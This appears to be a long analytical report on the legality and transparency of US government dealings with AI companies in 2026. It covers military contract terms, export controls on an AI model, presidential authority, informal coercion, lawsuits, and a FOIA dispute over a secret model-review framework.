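OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published extracts from the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, and adds some limits.

The models may not independently direct weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction does not apply where none of these requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

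OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 version of the directive by date, but its sentence about human control cites no date for the law, regulation and policy it mentions. Two contract-software founders raised the same doubt within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026).

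OpenAI lost some goodwill over the agreement. The Decoder reported that users rallied behind Anthropic and took its Claude app to the top of Apple's App Store. On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This contract therefore excludes the agencies with the most interest in surveillance, but the public may never see the terms of a later contract with them.

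OpenAI also relies heavily on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. These controls give it some chance of noticing a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic depended on a promise it could not check. OpenAI's claim that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons is less convincing, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network.

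| | Anthropic's earlier terms | The Pentagon's demand | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Specified uses forbidden | Every lawful use allowed | Every lawful use allowed, with added limits |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | Whatever the law allows | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Whatever the law allows | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control |
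| Can the company detect a breach? | It has no direct view of use | Not specified | Partly, through its own safeguards and cleared staff |

It is still unclear why the Pentagon accepted these controls. OpenAI's safeguards could block a request in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic could not do with a deployed model. The published extracts do not specify what happens if the safeguards block something the Pentagon considers lawful. Perhaps the Pentagon cared most about the principle that the law sets the limits, which OpenAI had conceded, while Anthropic wanted bans that the law does not contain. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic's public criticism had made a similar agreement with it politically impossible.

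Google and xAI do not appear to have published comparable contract language. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. His January memorandum requires the lawful-use clause in all AI contracts, so both companies have probably accepted some version of it in any new deal. Outsiders cannot tell whether they negotiated exceptions.

### An example: bought location data

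Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to work out who attended a series of protests in American cities, where those people live and whom they meet.

The law on this is unsettled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records on the open market. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy them for intelligence purposes. Other rules restrict what the military may collect about Americans, but suppose the department's lawyers conclude that the project complies with them.

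If the contract allows every lawful use, the supplier has no contractual reason to object once the lawyers have approved a use, unless a court later disagrees. That might happen years later, if someone affected found out and could sue.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would apply whatever the lawyers thought about warrants. The two sides could still argue about whether tracking several thousand protesters counts as "mass" surveillance, but the argument would be over a contract both had negotiated, not a legal question that government lawyers had answered privately. The ban would be hard to enforce, however, because Anthropic could not see the prompts and would probably never learn of the project.

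OpenAI's original wording would have given little protection. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. The lawyers could argue that the project had constraints, and that records anyone can buy are not private. The March amendment is much stronger because it covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Tracking the protesters would almost certainly violate it, even if the lawyers were right about the law. A contract that generally permits lawful use can therefore still contain a real prohibition, as long as the prohibition does not depend on what the law requires.

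The amendment still has a gap, because it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. If the office were tracking foreign visitors and the model also built profiles of the Americans they met, the Pentagon could argue that it had not deliberately monitored those Americans.

Fixed prohibitions can also rule out something that most people would want the government to do, such as searching a large set of travel records for a known attacker with a court's approval. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have worked poorly in an emergency.

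### Who should decide?

Hegseth's argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected the "tech executives" who wanted to restrict them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit, makes a more practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, it is uncertain whether an essential system will work.

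This is persuasive for a system that has to shoot down a missile within seconds, but much less so for the protest example, where a delay would endanger nobody. Voters also need to know what officials have done in order to hold them accountable. If the permitted uses are secret and the work is classified, an election gives the public little control over either.

The opposing view is that a company may refuse to sell its product for some purposes, and that the government's remedy is to buy from someone else. Thayer accepts that a company can walk away, so the disagreement is over whether it can sell with conditions and what the government may do to it if talks fail. Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians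 filed briefs on Anthropic's side. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, later joined those urging a rehearing. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation.

A right to refuse would not give the public much protection, however. Refusing protects a company's conscience and reputation, but it stops the government only if the company's competitors refuse as well. The Pentagon had little trouble replacing Anthropic, and signed with OpenAI on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Few companies make frontier models, and if all of them refused the same use, their executives would in effect be setting military policy.

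That is the best argument for leaving the limits to Congress. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and even if it built its own models. It would also address Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind and Hegseth's objection to unelected executives setting the limits. But Congress is slow, a definition of "autonomous weapon" could soon be out of date, and government lawyers would still interpret the law in private. Disputes over contracts would continue, because companies could still negotiate stricter terms, but the public could at least read the minimum rules.

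### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for information. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Neither provision forbids any use of AI. The Pentagon could therefore relax the directive's policy on human control and tell the committees afterwards, which might also weaken the limit in OpenAI's contract.

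The Anthropic dispute shows how little such a notice can contain. The procurement statute in the California case allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it required Hegseth to explain the designation to the relevant committees. He sent them letters, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the letters did not describe any less intrusive measures that the Pentagon had considered. The committees therefore could not tell from the letters whether he had looked for an alternative.

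A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. These reports could reveal a system that failed or behaved dangerously, but they would be less likely to reveal one that did what the Pentagon wanted for a purpose Congress had never debated.

Congress could also amend the 2018 statute to state whether it covers a supplier that openly restricts its own product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that legislators had different threats in mind when they passed it, and that the court's majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. An amendment would let companies negotiate over military uses without risking the label that Anthropic received, though it would not settle which uses are acceptable.

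## What legal authority does the executive have?

Anthropic could challenge its exclusion in court because Hegseth had invoked two specific statutes, and judges could compare his actions with the statutes' wording. Most of the other arrangements rest on much broader powers, and some need almost no legal authority.

### A basis for each kind of arrangement

The White House pledges require the least legal authority. A president may ask company executives to sign pledges, as anyone may, but he gains no power over them when they do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) points out that the Accord leaves open when the government may intervene. Officials who wanted to act against a signatory would need authority from some other law.

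CAISI relies on the general powers of its parent body, NIST, to test models. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to help develop voluntary standards for them, and it allows NIST's director to sign contracts and cooperative research agreements for that work. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, which Congress created in 1986, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities with a company, but not money. The laboratory must protect the company's trade secrets and may keep some results confidential for up to five years. NIST called its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are also cooperative research and development agreements. Either form would probably be lawful, because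 testing a model that its owner hands over is close to the measurement work Congress gave NIST.

The executive branch created CAISI without a statute, and FedScoop noted in June 2026 that it lacked formal authorisation. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do this by amending the 2020 act. There is no sign that Congress had passed the bill by early December.

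Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026, so its staff can lawfully spend the money. But because the centre exists only by executive decision, a commerce secretary can rename, shrink or close it, and Howard Lutnick has already renamed it. Nobody in government has to act on its findings either. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on what happened.

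The military contracts have the firmest legal basis. Congress has long authorised the Pentagon to buy goods and services under detailed rules on competition, pricing and audits. It also lets the Pentagon use "other transaction" agreements for research and prototypes. These are exempt from most procurement rules, which helps attract companies that find the rules too burdensome. The Pentagon used one for OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025. If a company wins such an agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a new competition. In 2025 it had to notify Congress's defence committees in advance only if a prototype agreement exceeded $500 million. Congress had therefore approved this flexible way of buying, but it had left the buyer and seller to decide how an AI model could be used.

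The 2026 review framework rests on an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to his officials. An order can direct how agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot give them new powers or by itself bind a private company. In a December 2025 order, for example, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler's point is compatible with the order, since a president can order a lawsuit but needs a court or Congress to remove a state law.

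In Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and within their existing funds, so they have to find their authority elsewhere. The NSA helps to protect national-security computer systems, and CISA can share information with companies. ONCD, which Congress created in the same defence act that contained the 2020 AI statute, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy. None of these mandates includes the power to license AI models.

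In 2023, by contrast, President Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, when he required developers to report on their most powerful models and their safety tests. Critics thought he had stretched the law, but because he had named it, they could argue about whether it applied.

### The export-control letter

The government's most forceful action against an AI model was a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on June 12. Export-control rules allow the department to inform a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it covered every foreign national anywhere.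 Anthropic even needed a licence to give its own foreign employees access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Bloomberg published the letter four days later, which let outsiders examine its legal argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from every country. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

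That section covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He may have been relying on the military-intelligence regulation, in which case its limited list of countries would again be a problem.

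A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department said that merely having potential access to a technology does not release it. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the relevant rule does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

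The department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Just Security suggests that officials may have had no alternative to such private orders while the government would not consider broader AI rules. That explains why an administration facing a real danger might stretch an old statute, but it does not make doing so lawful.

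### Justice Jackson's three categories

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Judges now rely most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, expressly or by implication. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where his authority depends heavily on events. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb".

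CAISI's voluntary testing fits fairly well into Jackson's first category because of the 2020 act. The review led by the NSA and ONCD is probably in the twilight zone, because Congress has neither told these bodies to examine commercial models before release nor forbidden them to examine models that developers offer. The government could also argue that Congress knew about model testing and let it continue. The Supreme Court gave weight to such acquiescence in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), when it upheld President Carter's and President Reagan's settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. But if the review is truly voluntary, the government barely needs this argument, because a developer that declines loses nothing.

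If officials would instead stop any developer from releasing a covered model without their approval, the government would need a statute. The export law is the obvious candidate, but even on a generous reading, it covers foreigners' access and would not obviously allow officials to keep a model from Americans. Trump's order would not help, because he disclaimed mandatory licensing in it.

A challenger would try to move the case into Jackson's third category. Truman's seizure belonged there because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and had chosen other procedures for strikes. Congress has not rejected model licensing in the same way. Licensing bills have stalled, but that can happen for many reasons. A challenger would do better to argue that Congress wrote a procedure for controlling emerging technologies and officials bypassed it. That argument could succeed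 if officials had used the export law as a threat to control domestic releases. Even if a court kept the case in the twilight zone, the government would have trouble, because Justice Hugo Black's main opinion for the Court in *Youngstown* required a president to find his power in a statute or the Constitution. Black did not think a wartime steel shortage was enough.

### Why an invitation escapes the usual procedure

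The Constitution gives Congress the power to make law, so an agency needs authority from a statute to write rules that bind companies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and explain its final decision. This process gives the people affected some say in what unelected officials decide and leaves a record that a court can check.

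An agency that only invites companies to do something doesn't change their legal rights. For that reason, it doesn't need a statute specifically authorizing the invitation or a public comment period, and courts will usually decline to review the invitation.

However, officials cannot avoid the procedure just by calling something voluntary. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out Environmental Protection Agency guidance on monitoring air pollution. The agency had described the guidance as non-binding, but the court concluded from how officials used it that it was binding in practice. A developer could make the same argument about the 2026 review framework if officials treated it as a condition of release.

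The government could point to several limits on the Administrative Procedure Act. The act exempts military functions from notice and comment, and it does not apply to the president. Congress also exempted decisions under the export law from most of the act, including its provisions on judicial review. Officials who control models through that law can therefore impose a binding requirement without asking for comments.

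Secrecy might weaken the framework's legal force. Under FOIA, the government generally cannot penalise someone for breaking a rule it should have published but did not, unless that person had actual notice of the rule. If the framework is such a rule, a small developer that officials never briefed could use this as a defence. The companies at the August 4 briefing would find that harder, since officials had told them what the framework contained.

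### What makes consent real?

A company can freely agree to something expensive. Contract law treats agreement as forced only when an improper threat leaves a person no reasonable alternative. Courts have drawn a similar distinction for governments, mainly in free speech cases.

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban anything, but it wrote to a book distributor, Max Silverstein, listing titles it found objectionable, thanking him in advance for his cooperation, and reminding him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done in response. Silverstein stopped selling the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court rejected the state's claim that he had chosen to cooperate, observing that people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats"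 of prosecution.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, was coercion rather than persuasion. It considered her words and tone, her power over Lloyd's, how Lloyd's understood her, and whether she had mentioned a penalty.

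*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, made such claims harder to bring. Two states and several social media users argued that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Court did not decide whether it had. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before much of the official pressure. To sue, the users therefore had to link a particular official's pressure to a particular removal and show that the same thing was likely to happen again.

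The table applies the *Vullo* factors to two events from earlier in 2026.

| | Vullo and Lloyd's, as the NRA alleged | Hegseth's demand to Anthropic, February | The request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | A private offer of leniency | A deadline of 5 p.m. on a set day | A "request", according to OpenAI; the exact words are not public |
| Power over the company | Could investigate and fine it | Could end its contracts and exclude it from others | Could restrict exports; had just done so to a competitor |
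| The company's response | Agreed to drop gun groups | Refused, then sued | Complied, though Altman called it "bad news" |
| Stated penalty | Enforcement over other violations | Exclusion, or compulsion under the Defense Production Act | None known |

Hegseth's demand looks more coercive, although he was also negotiating a purchase, and any buyer can threaten to go elsewhere. But he also threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from the military's partners, a power a customer does not need to get a product it prefers.

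The request to OpenAI is harder to judge because of the government's other powers over the company. A chief executive who gets a call from the White House knows about these powers even if nobody mentions them. The Pentagon buys OpenAI's models. The Commerce Department can decide which of its models need an export licence. If OpenAI wants to buy a large competitor, it must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and either can sue to stop the deal. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also investigating several leading AI companies and serves as vice chair of the White House task force on super intelligence, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

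*Bantam Books* shows that the official making the request need not hold the power to punish, since the Rhode Island commission relied on prosecutors. But the courts have always looked for some sign of a threat. If dependence on the government were enough, officials could hardly ask a large contractor for anything, even a reasonable delay to fix a dangerous flaw. But a rule that counted only spoken threats would give the least protection to the companies that depend on the government most, because officials never need to threaten them. *Vullo* allows for something between these two rules, since a court can consider the official's power and the company's fears as well as the words.

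Officials who linked a request to an unrelated decision, such as a contract or a merger, would give a court good evidence of coercion. The harm a company suffers by refusing is weak evidence on its own. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that joining the review may be close to mandatory because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Reputational damage is not coercion if it comes from customers who distrust an unreviewed model, but scrutiny that officials impose as punishment would be.

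These precedents protect speech, and it is unclear how far they apply to software releases. Judges might decide that a model's answers are speech, or that delaying a product for security reasons has little to do with its message. A company that lost the speech argument would have to show that officials had exceeded their statutory powers.

### Regulation by deal

In *Regulation by Deal* (2009), the legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring argue that officials acted more like dealmakers than regulators during the 2008 American financial rescue. Officials negotiated with one company at a time, usually over a weekend, and looked for a statute to support what they wanted to do. The Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a Depression-era emergency power, and the government took almost 80% of the company in return. Davidoff and Zaring argue that the law still shaped these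 deals but constrained officials only loosely.

It is also doubtful that large banks freely accepted government money during the 2008 financial crisis. On October 13, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine of them to Washington and asked them to accept $125 billion. All nine signed that day, but the talking points for the meeting, made public later, included a warning that if a bank did not like the idea, its "regulator will require it in any circumstance".

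The AI arrangements closely resemble the government's deals during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt separately with the Pentagon and got very different results, much as officials had rescued one bank, Bear Stearns, and let another, Lehman Brothers, fail. Officials in 2008 could say they had no time for anything else, and some of their deals probably prevented a worse collapse.

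When the executive governs by deal, the parties can protect their own interests, but outsiders cannot. A bank's competitors, creditors and customers had no part in the weekend negotiations of 2008, whereas a rule would at least have treated similar companies alike. Congress partly made up for this by passing a rescue act within weeks of the first big bailouts, which created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The public also knew the price of each deal. The AI review has no such statute, and outsiders don't know what either side gave up.

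### Agency threats

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu defends informal pressure, including warning letters, public statements and private meetings. He thinks it works best when an industry is changing quickly and nobody understands it well. A formal rule takes years to write, and it may settle a question before anyone has the facts and then be hard to remove. A threat takes little effort to make and is easy to withdraw if it proves mistaken. Wu does not recommend the method for mature industries, where officials know enough to write a proper rule.

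AI seems a good example of what he had in mind. A binding rule written in April 2026 in response to Mythos would have covered capabilities that developers might surpass by the end of the year.

If a company gives in, an unlawful threat works as well as a lawful one. No court examines the threat, and officials never have to produce evidence. Officials also have little reason to adopt a formal rule, which would take more work and could be struck down. Wu's argument depends on uncertainty being temporary, but AI may keep changing quickly for many years, and each new model could justify another year of informal control.

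Wu's defence also fits some of the AI arrangements better than others, because it is most persuasive when an agency could write a binding rule but chooses to warn first. ONCD, however, has no power to make rules for AI models. An agency that issues a public warning also tells a whole industry what it wants, whereas officials explained the 2026 review framework to a few companies in private.

### Who could sue?

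To bring a case in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. If officials forced a developer to withhold a model, the developer could easily meet this test. The executive order's statement that it creates no enforceable rights would not stop the developer from arguing that officials had violated a statute or the Constitution.

Customers can sometimes sue as well. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software, sued on June 23 to overturn the export order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claims a contractual right to use the model, so it can point to something it lost. Causation is also much easier to show than in *Murthy*, because the order named the models and Anthropic then turned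 them off.

Legion still faces serious obstacles. Because the export law is exempt from ordinary judicial review, Legion must show something close to a plain excess of power or a constitutional violation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass". Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim even in a ruling that otherwise largely favoured the company. The government can also argue that the case became moot when the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway, especially if officials could easily do the same thing again.

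A company that wanted early access to a model and did not get it would have a harder case to prove, because it would have to show that officials had kept it off the list of trusted partners. The developer might never have proposed it. An open-source developer could claim that secret rules put it at a disadvantage, but probably only once officials had delayed one of its models or were about to. Ordinary citizens who object to the arrangements have no injury of their own that a court would recognise. Under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), individual members of Congress usually can't sue over lost legislative power either. A group such as Protect Democracy can sue for records it has requested, but that does not entitle it to a ruling on whether the review is lawful.

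This leaves the large developers, which have the strongest claims but the least reason to sue. A company that joins the review learns its terms early and may win government business. It will also need the same officials again for its next model, perhaps within months, while a lawsuit could last for years. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in twelve days, faster than almost any court would have ruled.

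After the AIG rescue, a judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its authority but ordered no remedy. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, had sued over the stake the government took in return for its loan. The judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, but awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court ruled that Starr could not bring the claim because it belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to join the lawsuit in 2013.

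## What can Congress, courts and the public find out?

People who have no standing to challenge the 2026 review framework can still ask to read it. Under FOIA, they don't have to give a reason, and the agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy filed a request in August 2026. After twelve weeks and a lawsuit, it had only a list of the records.

### From request to refusal

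On August 7 the group sent nearly identical requests to four agencies: ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. It asked for the text or terms of both the framework and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, the companies involved in each and the legal authority for each, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). It also asked for faster handling, which FOIA offers to groups that mainly spread information if the public urgently needs the information.

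ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office wanted the request delivered another way, and the other two agencies missed the ten-day deadline for answering, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). ONCD's excuse has some basis, since it reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). But it processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13 new ones, so it was catching up.

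Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and the release of records by September 30. Judges rarely set such dates in FOIA cases, but they have done so when records would soon lose their value. The group cited one order for records about the census before the count closed, and another for records about a president's impeachment before the trial ended. Its own deadline was less firm, because Congress was already considering an extension of the legal protections GOLD EAGLE relies on, which were due to expire on September 30. The group also argued, fairly, that the records would quickly go stale because new models were going through the review every few weeks, but that argument didn't support any particular date.

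The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information, so the judge may never have had to rule. On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30, a month later than the group had wanted, and released no records.

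### What the list of records shows

ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which law professor Robert Vaughn sought the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The appeals court in Washington required agencies to explain their refusals in detail, because nobody can argue effectively about a document they have never seen.

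Bot Mutiny gives the figures. One page number appears in two entries, and the total below counts that page once.

| Withheld material | Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, July 31 | 1 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Messages to AI companies naming cleared trusted partners | 28 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | |

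The strangest item is the draft order, which the government cites as the record that covers the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. But it dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order and more than two months before officials finished the framework. If the four agencies searched properly, they hold no later document that identifies the authority for either programme. That would fit with the signed order, which names no statute. Other agencies may have their own analysis, though, since neither the NSA nor the Justice Department is a defendant.

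When Protect Democracy narrowed its request, it limited its demand for records naming the companies in each programme to trusted partners. In neither version did it ask for test results or for officials' correspondence with companies about delaying a release. If it won everything it asked for, the public would get seven pages of rules, a draft order and the names of some customers. The records would not show what testers found in GPT-6 Astra. They probably wouldn't show what officials said to OpenAI before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 either, unless the June 25 message includes it.

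### What a judge would ask

In a FOIA case, the agency has to justify each exemption, and the judge may read the records in private. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD claims that none of the 60 pages contains such a part. That is hard to believe of the framework, because Trump has already published the 30-day limit on government access and the subjects that the confidentiality terms must cover, so releasing sentences that repeat those facts would reveal nothing new.

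Exemption 1 protects national-security secrets. In a privacy group's case against several agencies, the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated that the information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, and that officials must have classified it properly. A judge would want to know who classified the framework, when, and what harm its release could do. The order has three levels of secrecy, for information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". ONCD's letter refers to "grave damage", which does not match any of the three. That may only be loose drafting, but the government would have to be more exact in a sworn statement. Judges usually accept officials' predictions of harm if they are plausible, so Exemption 1 is probably the government's best argument, provided that the framework was properly classified.

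Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn the government about cyberattacks. The act keeps secret the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share, such as the technical signature of a piece of malicious software. Seven pages of rules written by officials don't seem to be either. The partner messages fit the act slightly better because companies did send ONCD their customer lists, but a customer's name doesn't describe a threat.

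The Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a 2025 surveillance case in which Exemptions 1 and 3 raised the same question, because both protected intelligence activities, sources and methods. ONCD can't combine the two exemptions so easily, because the 2015 act protects a different kind of information. The act's expiry should make no difference here, because it still protects information that companies shared before it lapsed, and the last message dates from September 17.

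ONCD's argument for hiding the customers' names under Exemption 4 is stronger. This exemption covers confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer would rarely publish its customer list. But the messages also record which customers officials cleared, and that was the government's own decision. A judge might protect the names and order the release of the rest, including the dates, the number of partners and any reasons given. The claim would be weak for a partner that had announced its own early access.

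Exemption 5 covers internal documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice or discussion before a decision. The draft order, the only record said to address legal authority, is a typical example. The government will probably win any lawsuit over it, so it is among the records least likely to be released.

Withholding the framework is harder to defend under Exemption 5. The privilege for internal deliberation protects the advice that leads to a decision but not the rules an agency then applies, as the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The exemption also requires that a document be internal. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Court refused to treat letters between officials and Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. Officials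 explained the framework to AI companies, which also have their own interests in how the review works.

The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect a final document. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of President Obama's directive on global development because officials had circulated it widely as policy rather than treating it as confidential advice. Whether the privilege protects the framework may therefore depend on how many people in government have a copy.

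By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

### Was the framework classified?

In early August a White House official defended the refusal to publish, telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Protect Democracy treats this as an admission that the framework was not classified. The official did not quite say so, but the remark makes little sense otherwise. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Less than three months later ONCD claimed that the framework was a national-security secret.

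Officials may have classified the framework in between. The 2009 order allows this even after a FOIA request, but the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification must take part or direct the work, and must consider each document separately. The order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. If officials classified the framework only after Protect Democracy sued, a judge would probably examine their reasons more closely.

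Perhaps only a paragraph or two is secret, such as a description of the threshold for covered models. If so, the official's remark would be roughly accurate, but ONCD would have trouble explaining why it withheld the other pages under Exemption 1.

Another possibility is that the framework was classified all along and the official misspoke. People generally need a security clearance to receive classified information, but officials could have limited the August 4 briefing to company employees who hold one, as some at large AI companies do. ONCD also claims Exemption 1 for the partner messages, which it emailed to companies, although nobody may send classified information by ordinary email. A judge could settle much of this by asking for the markings on the documents, the date of each classification decision and the system that carried the messages.

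Neither telling a few companies about the framework nor a leak by itself ends its protection, because courts look for an official disclosure to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the White House meetings, that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and excludes open models. The public therefore knows some of the contents but can't check them against the text.

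### Should the White House publish it?

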